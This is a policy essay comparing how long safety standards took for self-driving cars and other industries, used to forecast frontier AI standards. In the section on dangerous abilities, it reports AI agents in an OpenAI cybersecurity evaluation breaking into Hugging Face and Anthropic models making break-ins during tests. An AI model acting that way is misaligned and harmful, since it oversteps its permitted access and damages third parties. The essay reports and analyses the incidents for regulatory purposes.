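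British safety regulation requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A committee writing AI standards could adopt this principle without agreeing on a numerical limit on risk, but somebody would still have to judge what "grossly" means for a risk to everybody.

Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance and think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method, so they have reason to stress what other industries do better. They want research on frontier AI equivalents of the car industry's integrity levels. But they object to turning safety arguments into fixed rules, because they think a safety case should change as the system does. A standard based on their advice would probably resemble ISO/PAS 8800, with an agreed method for arguing that a system is safe but no pass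 mark.

### Rules for a few dangerous abilities

A committee can write a standard that covers only some of what a model can do. Company frameworks and the EU's code already concentrate on a few severe risks, and most company frameworks set capability thresholds for them. These thresholds are based on what a model can do in a test rather than how often it causes harm. If a model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack on a hospital, it hardly matters how many criminals use the model or how well the hospital protects itself. Barrett and colleagues examined this "inability" argument, which avoids most of the trouble with exposure and controllability.

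A developer can rely on a model's inability to cause serious harm only until the model passes the capability threshold. After that, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, and the number and skill of the attackers matter again. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to measure how much risk remains afterward.

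It has become hard to argue that standards can't be written for AI cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR published reports on the attack in August, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. The Hugging Face attack had a known victim and date, and investigators used records to trace it to particular agents. A standard for frontier AI would therefore address harm that has already happened, as well as hypothetical harm.

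Tracing an incident still leaves much to do before the risk can be measured. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people, so breaking into a company's computers would not count. Calculating a failure rate also requires choosing what to divide the number of incidents by, such as the number of evaluations, agents or hours of running time. And a standard that applied only to the release of a finished model would have missed the break-in, because it happened during testing. This supports the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that safety cases for frontier AI don't cover development enough.

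But a committee can learn from a break-in without knowing how often break-ins happen. It can require developers to isolate test environments from the internet, watch what agents do in them, and make sure somebody can stop a test quickly. These requirements make sense after one serious failure, however likely or unlikely another one is.

### Security and reporting before measurement

Some useful duties don't require an estimate of risk. For example, a developer can protect a model's parameters from theft without knowing how likely theft is. ETSI published its European standard on AI security in January 2026, while the definition of frontier harm was still in dispute.

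Incident reporting is similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes it as formally notifying an authority when an event meets defined criteria. The criteria have to be specific, because vague ones would lead companies to report different things, and very broad ones would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. So a committee still has to agree on a list of harmful events, which is easier than agreeing on how likely they are.

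The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs mainly to voluntary sharing. Its members have shared information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under an agreement signed in March 2025. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in keeping mandatory reporting narrow, but it reasonably argues that companies will share less if anything they say can trigger a legal duty.

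In the United States, operators of automated vehicles must report even minor crashes, and Waymo takes the crashes in its safety comparison from those reports. Human drivers report fewer of their crashes, and by an official estimate the police never hear about 60% of those with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Without the reporting requirement for automated vehicles, outsiders would find it much harder to check the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. A reporting standard for frontier AI could likewise supply some of the data that a tested limit needs, but not the unit of exposure.

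### One forecast for processes, another for limits

The differences between crashes and frontier AI harms give little reason to expect a process standard for frontier AI to arrive later than the car record suggests. A committee can require developers to list severe risks, test for dangerous abilities, secure the model and report incidents, and can leave the hardest definitions to each developer's own safety case. ISO's car committee did much the same when it left developers to build their own assurance arguments. Disagreement over which hazards to include might delay the standard by some months, but the forecast of January 2032 for a counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't need to change.

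The car industry has a definition of harm, a unit and a baseline, but more than eleven years after Autopilot it still has no agreed test limit for learned driving systems. The same delay after ChatGPT would last until January 2034. That date is a minimum, because the delay for cars hasn't ended.

Frontier AI would also have to go through steps that were already complete for cars when Autopilot arrived. Suppose developers and regulators agreed on a unit of exposure in December 2026. Collecting data might then take about five and a half years, the time between Waymo's first driverless public rides and its March 2026 figures. If a standard took another three years, and the proposal and ballot a few months, the limit would appear around the end of 2035 at best. This is a rough guess based on one company's record, and it assumes an agreement that does not exist.

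A narrower limit could come much sooner. For instance, a committee might set a maximum score on a fixed set of questions about biological weapons, which any competent laboratory could check in a few days. But a model that met this limit could still pose almost any level of risk to people, because the limit applies only to its test score.

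## Does an existing approval system bring standards sooner?

An approval system does more to make a standard binding than to get it written sooner. The countries that approve cars before sale spent about ten years on a regulation for automated driving, and it was still not in force in December 2026. Neither the European Union nor the United States licenses frontier models, yet Europe had enforceable duties for them within four years of ChatGPT's release. The lack of an approval system is therefore a weak reason to expect a longer delay for frontier AI than for cars.

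### How approval changes the lag

An authority that has to accept or reject a product needs criteria, so it has a reason to press for standards. Companies also have a reason to want standards, because they can't sell their products until the authority knows what to check. Once the authority adopts a standard as its criterion, companies have to follow it.

An approval system can also shorten the measured lag even when a rule takes just as long to write. Suppose a rule takes six years to write. If companies may sell the product from the start, the lag is six years. If the authority keeps the product off the market for the first five years, the lag is one year.

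Something similar happened with cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic jams but need a driver ready to take over. UN Regulation No. 157 on these systems took effect in January 2021. Honda put the first such car on sale in Japan about six weeks later, so the lag was slightly negative. This was good for road users, because nobody could buy the system before a rule covered it. But the lag doesn't measure how long the rule took to write.

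### Approval by an authority or certification by the maker

Under a 1958 UN agreement, a carmaker submits a new vehicle type to a national authority. The authority, usually with help from a testing company, checks that the type meets the UN's technical regulations and that the factory can keep building cars that match the type. Other countries that apply the same regulations must accept the result and, according to AFP, let the car be sold without further controls.

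In the United States, carmakers check their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and certify that they comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then investigate defects and order recalls. By law, these standards must be objective. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a carmaker to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Bloomberg News, *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026).

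Self-certification makes software safety much harder to regulate in the United States. An approval authority can reject a safety case if the evidence is weak, but a maker that judges its own safety case will nearly always pass it. Self-certification therefore needs tests with clear results, which are the hardest part of a standard to write for learned driving systems.

The federal standards mostly cover parts such as brakes, headlights and airbags. In 2021 the blog Safe Autonomy noted that they contained no requirements for software safety. Driverless taxis could comply by keeping the steering wheel and pedals, and most still do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). A maker that wants to leave out these controls can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but by June 2026 NHTSA had granted only one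 such exemption for commercial use. Waymo was therefore able to open its driverless service to the public in 2020 without meeting any federal standard for its software.

NHTSA has mainly supervised these services after the fact. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. Before then, it often learned about them from the news. It received 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in the second half of 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Its follow-up on these reports and on those about driver assistance had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

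On 10 March 2026, almost five and a half years after Waymo's first public driverless rides, NHTSA announced that it would write performance requirements for automated driving. Morrison hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would be about eight years after those first rides.

Written standards already existed, but companies could ignore them, so a lack of standards didn't cause the delay. UL 4600, the American standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles, came out before Waymo's public rides, even though no approval authority was waiting for it. According to the blog Safe Autonomy, the US Department of Transportation had already proposed that companies conform to UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The blog's author sits on the American voting committees for all three, so he naturally wants companies to use them. But he also reported that he had found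 no carmaker that clearly claimed full conformity with ISO 26262 for its vehicles.

Companies can also call for binding federal rules to avoid 50 different sets of state rules. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo and Tesla asked Congress in February for federal safety standards.

### What makers must prove under the UN regulation

The new UN regulation covers vehicles that do all the driving themselves under stated conditions. In a session report published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Canadian delegate traced the work back a decade to earlier UN groups on automated driving and steering. The responsible UN working party spent about five years on the draft itself, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafting group held 11 hybrid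 and 24 online meetings in the last two years.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes what a maker has to provide:

- It must run a safety management system from development until after the cars are on the road, with regular internal and independent audits.
- It must define the operational design domain, including roads, speeds, weather and other traffic.
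- It must submit a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It also has to show that its simulations are realistic enough to rely on.
- After launch, it must monitor the cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.
- The cars must record safety-related data in a standard format and protect it from tampering.

The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests if it doubts the evidence. The performance requirements are general and set no numerical limits. For example, one requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The UN also says the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Approval authorities will have to decide how a maker can show this.

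Some basic questions were still open a month before the vote. A group called Sentient Futures wanted the definition of "other road user" to include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviour that the car must handle, and some experts asked whether the wider definition would also require it to respond to insects. They postponed the question until after adoption.

The text makes parts of the industry's existing voluntary standards binding. The international associations of carmakers and suppliers said it was based on established standards and the safety case approach. UL 4600, a voluntary standard, required safety cases six years before the UN vote. The approval system followed the voluntary standards in this respect, and there is little sign that it made them appear sooner.

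### Adopted in June 2026, in force in January 2027

On 24 June 2026, countries adopted the same technical requirements under two agreements. Under one of them, the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. AFP reports that more than half of that agreement's 62 parties voted, all in favour.

The second vote was held under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't require members to recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs lists 12 parties in favour, counting the EU as one, and three abstentions, while AFP counts 13 in favour. The parties that voted in favour are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, but the vote itself doesn't change their laws. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. China plans mandatory national standards with more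 detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

Press reports disagreed about when the regulation under the 1958 agreement would take effect. Global Issues, republishing the UN's news service, said it would take effect in about a month. AFP quoted the working party's secretary, who expected it to take effect in January 2027.

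In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) confirmed what the secretary had said and gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which is very unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The lag is therefore longer if it is measured to when the regulation becomes enforceable rather than to when it was adopted. From Autopilot, it will be eleven years and three months instead of ten years and eight months. Waymo's public driverless rides are a fairer starting point, because the regulation doesn't cover driver assistance, and from there the lag will be six years and three months.

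If NHTSA meets its deadline, countries with type approval will have been about two years faster than the United States. Part of the difference is that the UN regulation was easier to write, because it relies on the approval authority's judgement, while NHTSA is planning driving tests with measurable results. The two systems also did not work separately, since American officials co-chaired the group that wrote the UN text.

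### Who can stop a frontier model?

No authority in the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its release. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq has reported the first use of the investigatory powers. This system is closer to American car regulation than to type approval, since the company decides when to release and the authority can intervene afterwards. But the AI Act's duties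 cover the risks of the model itself, whereas NHTSA still has no standard for driving software.

US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order rules out any licensing or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30 after concerns about competitiveness.

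The review concerns cyberattacks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a secret benchmark and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to design the voluntary framework for early access. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) that an official said the framework was final in August, but the government had not published it by mid-October.

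In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could still share those models with foreign governments. The review is voluntary, so "licensing" is too strong a word, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a review. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in 2026, so it evidently doesn't need a licensing system to stop a model.

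The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the government's testing centre for AI, but it can't block a release. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the order gave the secret benchmark to other agencies.

### Auditors without criteria

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to an audit system, with its outside auditors and board committees. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies are to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the board members are to make sure the company fixes any problems the audits find. Nobody can enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

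According to the dates Reuters reported, the companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The auditors could become an important source of demand for a common standard, because they can't compare two companies that each wrote their own criteria. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and they can also choose criteria they already meet.

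The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes more independent assessment for the government's review. The NSA's director currently sets the benchmark and decides which models it covers, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The assessors would be research centres that already work for the government, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They have suitable staff and secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

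These centres would be more independent of developers than an auditor the developer pays, but less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, one of the centres' main customers. The proposal also covers only the secret cyber benchmark, so it wouldn't give the public a standard to read.

State laws mainly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists Illinois among the states with important AI laws, but for its rules on AI in recruitment and employment, not frontier AI. The list only covers laws up to July 2026.

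| Law or programme | What happens before release | What happens afterwards | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | developer notifies the Commission and manages risks | Commission can investigate, fine and order withdrawal | supervision, no licence |
| Executive Order 14409 | government may get up to 30 days' access | no published duties | voluntary review |
| White House accord | company monitors its models | auditor and board committee check the company | voluntary audit |
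| California law | developer publishes a framework and a model report | developer reports incidents | disclosure |
| New York law, from January 2027 | developer publishes a framework | developer reports incidents | disclosure |

Published promises can have some legal force even without a standard. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publishes a safety framework and doesn't follow it risks being accused of deception. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

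### China's filing system and its standard

China has something close to an approval system for AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review the filing and often test the service, and the provider must wait for them to accept it.

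Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot had been in limited testing since March 2023. Baidu opened it to the general public on 31 August, when the first group of companies received permission. This was two weeks after the measures took effect. The regulator therefore held products back for some months, but approved them before there was a detailed public standard to judge them by.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released a draft of that standard in October 2023 and published the final document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. Providers were told to assess themselves against every requirement in it before filing, which made it effectively compulsory even though it was a technical document and not a national standard. The formal national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as voluntary, but a company that ignores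 it will have difficulty with its filing.

| Chinese document | Lag from ChatGPT (November 2022) | Lag from Ernie Bot's public opening (August 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| TC260-003, published February 2024 | 1 year 3 months | 6 months |
| GB/T 45654-2025, published April 2025 | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 8 months |
| GB/T 45654-2025, in force November 2025 | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 2 months |

The first column is the better guide to how fast the committee worked, because holding back Ernie Bot's release shortened the interval in the second. Even so, China published its national standard nine months before ETSI published its European standard on AI security. A committee can work faster when a regulator needs its document to process a queue of applicants. But one country is not much evidence, and the Chinese government has more influence over its standards committees than most governments have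 over theirs, so it might have got a standard quickly without the filing system.

TC260-003 has pass marks, which the standards for AI in cars lack. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

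These limits were quick to write because they concern content. TC260-003 lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. It also tells providers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological weapons. But it has no test or pass mark for any of these.

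A 90% pass mark would be useless for catastrophic risks anyway. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome answers, but one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be too many. China's short lag is therefore evidence about standards for chatbot content. Its lag for standards on catastrophic risk is still growing, as it is in every other country.

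### Legal duties have already come sooner than for cars

Europe and the United States have no approval systems for frontier models. This doesn't change the forecast of January 2032 for a consensus standard comparable to ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in cars, because no authority needed that document to approve cars either. If the United States or the EU introduced licensing for frontier models, China's experience suggests that a standard could come a year or more sooner, especially if the licensing authority at first accepted a document that a committee could write quickly.

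At least in Europe, the car delay is too long a forecast for enforceable AI law. The EU's duties for the most capable models became enforceable three years and eight months after ChatGPT, without relying on an approval system. The UN regulation on automated driving will take six years and three months from Waymo's rides, or more than eleven years from Autopilot. The comparison is fair because both texts are about managing risk and neither sets numerical limits.

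In the United States, the lag by the same measure has not ended for either industry. By December 2026 it had reached six years and two months for driverless cars and four years and one month for frontier AI. NHTSA has a deadline in mind for driverless cars, but there is no comprehensive federal AI law and the White House prefers self-policing, so the American lag for frontier AI could easily become longer than the one for driverless cars.

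A future AI standard could also become binding faster in Europe than standards do in the car industry. UL 4600 existed for more than six years before safety cases became compulsory under the UN regulation. If the Commission ever requests a harmonised standard on general-purpose models, that standard would bring legal benefits as soon as the Commission cited it.

### When the tests are wrong for the product

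An approval system could also do harm by locking in tests that suit an older product. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) warns that detailed engineering standards take too long for technology that changes quickly. NHTSA began work on a safety standard for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued it in 2010. The paper also notes that American rules still required side-view mirrors, although cars that replaced them with cameras and screens had been available in Europe since 2016.

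The trouble in the mirror example came from a rule that required a particular part. If the rule had required a clear view to the side and rear instead, a camera could have met it. The example doesn't count against approval itself, because Europe is the place with type approval.

Many such rules seem ill-suited to driverless cars. In 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters in vehicles without manual controls, and it also wants to remove the requirement for a brake pedal. Another proposal deals with a label that makers must attach on the driver's side, even in cars with no driver. The UN had to amend about 90 existing regulations alongside the new one.

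An AI authority could make the same mistake with more serious results. The secret American benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model could stay below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon. If a licence depended on that benchmark, the developer could truthfully say the government had approved its model. Outside researchers couldn't show the benchmark was out of date, because they aren't allowed to see it.

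The GW Regulatory Studies Center would rather rely on general oversight and recalls until a technology matures. Safe Autonomy replies that this can mean waiting for people to get hurt. Tesla cars using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles eleven times over three and a half years before NHTSA acted. Recalls are an even weaker safeguard for frontier AI if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or if people have already downloaded the model.

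NHTSA is trying a partial solution for driverless cars that need exemptions. It used to set fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which didn't work for software that kept improving. Under an approach it announced in June 2025, an exemption would keep the vehicles under NHTSA's oversight permanently. A separate document would set the operating conditions, and the agency could change it later, for instance to let a company expand a small, slow service. An AI authority could similarly approve a developer's safety process and revise the conditions for each new model. The authority would need enough experts to make these revisions every few weeks.

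## How much can one industry's delay predict?

One industry's delay can suggest why standards come late, but it can't show how late they will be in another industry. We need several industries to estimate a range of dates. The five finished cases compared below took between two and a half and 23 years, so the forecast depends mainly on which of them we think resemble frontier AI.

### Opposite lessons from the same cars

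In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum), Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, uses cars to argue for earlier rules for AI. In 2016 she asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles, a few weeks before a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot. The government did not act, and she counts at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to AI in cars since then. She says driving software and ChatGPT work on the same principles, and she wants agencies to limit risky AI instead of leaving the solutions to industry.

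Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They criticise Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have helped driverless cars spread, and note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They conclude that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. The bills would probably have prevented very few, since Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in Phoenix.

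In The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, Frazier had earlier used car safety to argue that AI and other emerging technologies need rules that anticipate risks. His model was the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit whose published crash tests led carmakers to change their designs even where no law required it.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with government crash tests. NHTSA crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The government's AI testing centre has $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, and there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. The criticism is fair, but it compares AI with the most mature part of car safety. Crash tests measure what a collision does to the people in the car, and NHTSA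 still has no standard for software that drives cars.

These writers disagree partly because they are discussing different products. Cummings covers both driver assistance and driverless cars, while Frazier and Thierer write about driverless cars. Waymo's figures suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but those figures draw on mandatory crash reports, so even the best evidence for regulating only after seeing results depends on some early regulation.

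None of these writers gives a year for frontier AI standards, and no known published forecast derives one from the car delay. January 2032 is a simple extrapolation that none of them has endorsed.

### Which similarities matter

An argument from analogy infers that two things that are alike in known ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He concluded that the planets might also have inhabitants.

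Counting similarities like these is a poor way to test an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows this with the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the extra similarity weakens the argument.

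The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy between two cases supports a prediction only if the features they share are causally connected to the outcome. Earth and Mars both have moons, but this is evidence of life on Mars only if moons have something to do with life. She also required that the two cases not differ in any essential property. Physicists had used the flow of fluids as a model for heat, but on Hesse's view they had to give up the analogy once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

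The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction, but the strong correlation made his prediction plausible. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

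Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, avoids these problems by asking two questions:

- What connects the shared features to the outcome in the known case?
- Is there a critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case?

For cars, the formal standards project seems to have started at least five years after Autopilot and depended on ISO 21448, and carmakers could sell learned driving software in the meantime. This explanation of the delay doesn't depend on how neural networks work. Cummings may be right that cars and chatbots rest on the same principles, but we could infer little from that about how long a standards committee takes.

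The delay depends more on who needs the standard and who can block it than on the technology. Frontier developers, like carmakers, can sell their product without a standard, which supports a forecast of a long delay. However, formal work on frontier risks began sooner after ChatGPT than the car project did after Autopilot, which weakens that forecast. Technology matters when it determines whether a committee can measure a risk, but that mainly affects tested limits, which the car industry doesn't have either.

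With a single industry, though, we can't check this explanation. The five-year delay before the car project may have had a cause nobody has noticed, and we have no correlation like Franklin's to rely on instead.

### Forecasting from past cases

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular information, which concerns the case being forecast, from distributional information, which concerns similar cases. In a forecast of a novel's sales, singular information includes its author and plot, while distributional information includes how many copies novels usually sell. People tend to rely on singular information even when it is poor, and so underestimate how long their projects will take. Each possible mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large.

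Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's experience of this mistake on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked about similar teams, and said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought his own team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

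Reference-class forecasting, as Flyvbjerg describes it, has three steps: choosing a class of past cases, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new case in that distribution. The class must be large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its cases are comparable to the new one. The British government adopted the method in 2004 for large transport projects, for which there is plenty of data on past outcomes. Rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7% more than forecast.

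Singular information still counts. Kahneman and Tversky recommend a forecast between the average of the class and the estimate from the case itself, closer to the average when outcomes are hard to predict:

*forecast = class average + predictability × (estimate from the case − class average)*

Predictability runs from 0 to 1. On ISO's timetables, the American project on frontier risks, INCITS 594202x, would finish five to six and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The delay for car safety standards is about nine years. With a predictability of one half, the forecast is roughly midway between the two, at about seven and a half years, or spring 2030. One half is a guess, because estimating predictability requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes, and there isn't one for AI standards.

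Reference class forecasting is weakest for new technology. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder when there are few precedents, and that past cases may not predict extreme outcomes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as both an art and a science. With so few precedents, choosing a class for frontier AI is mostly a matter of judgment.

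### How wide a range do past cases give?

Suppose we know the lags in *n* past cases, and they come from the same distribution as the next one. If the order of the cases makes no difference either, statisticians call them exchangeable. Each of the *n* + 1 lags is then equally likely to be the longest, ignoring ties, so the next lag has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of being the longest. It has the same chance of being the shortest. The chance that it falls between the shortest and longest past lags is therefore:

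*1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)*

| Past cases | Chance that the next lag falls within their range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 19 | 90% |

With only one case, we can't see how much delays vary between industries. If cars are our only evidence, the delay for frontier AI is as likely to be longer than nine years as shorter, and we can't tell by how much.

Even these percentages overstate how much one industry's delay can predict, because they assume the industries are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could say in advance which should take longest. But we know that only some industries need an authority's approval. Committees also learn from each other, so a later industry may start with a method that an earlier one had to invent.

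Comparisons between industries are also subject to survivorship bias, because people remember the industries that eventually got a standard and rarely include those that never did, which have the longest lags.

### Delays in other industries

| Case | Start and end | Lag | Product cycle | Developers | Approval system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early aviation | first powered flight, 1903; Air Commerce Act, 1926 | about 23 years | irregular | many small builders | none before the Act |
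| Recombinant DNA | genes moved into bacteria, November 1973; NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years 7 months | weeks or months per experiment | mostly university laboratories | none, but a dominant funder |
| Payment cards online | Amazon opens, July 1995; joint security standard, December 2004 | 9 years 5 months | a few years per card | five large card networks | none, but binding contracts |
| Machine learning in medical devices | first autonomous AI diagnosis, April 2018; US guidance on planned changes, December 2024 | 6 years 8 months | software updates within months | over a hundred companies | yes |
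| Machine learning in aircraft | committee formed 2019; standard not known to be out by December 2026 | open, about 7 years of work so far | often over ten years per airliner type | two dominant airliner makers and their suppliers | yes |

For about two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight, American pilots needed no licence and nobody inspected their aircraft. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, aircraft manufacturers asked for federal standards because people would not buy tickets if they associated flying with death. Barnstormers, who performed stunts at fairs, resisted regulation because they feared they couldn't operate under it. In 1923 alone, barnstorming accidents killed 85 people. The manufacturers got their law in 1926, and the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the 1920s rate.

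Aviation is a good example of how need and obstruction affect the delay, but counting 23 years from 1903 to the 1926 law exaggerates it. Hardly anybody could buy a flight in 1903, and the first scheduled passenger airline opened in 1914, twelve years before the law.

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1973, researchers showed that bacteria could copy genes inserted from another organism. Some biologists worried about creating dangerous microbes, and in July 1974 they publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines 16 months later, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier.

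Like frontier AI, this was a case of severe harm that nobody had measured. But the researchers themselves asked for rules, and they had no product on the market to protect. The NIH also paid for much of the work, so a university that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, was approved in October 1982. Measured from that approval, the lag is minus six years and four months, because the guidelines came first.

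Online shopping gave criminals a new way to steal payment card numbers in bulk. Visa started its own security programme for shops in 2001, and other networks had theirs, so a shop that took several cards faced several sets of rules. In December 2004 the networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. They could enforce it without a government by writing it into their contracts with banks, which passed the requirement on to shops.

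Like frontier AI, this case involves a handful of private companies and no licensing. But the card networks wrote rules that mainly other companies had to follow, whereas frontier developers would be writing rules for themselves. That gives developers less reason to hurry, so nine years looks optimistic.

**Medical devices.** In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. A maker that later retrained such a model might have to submit a new application. In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers describe future changes and how they will test them in a plan, which the FDA would approve together with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance two years later.

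This guidance took more than six and a half years, even though the makers wanted it and the FDA needed a way to deal with their updates. It took 29 years if we count from 1995, when the FDA approved PAPNET, a neural network for checking cervical smears.

Machine learning can't be certified for safety-critical roles in airliners until makers show that it meets the same rigorous requirements as other flight-critical systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Makers and authorities therefore need a standard. Industry standards can help greatly with approval. In November 2026 the FAA accepted a single specification as a way of meeting 65 sections of its aircraft rules, though makers may still propose other ways, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*.

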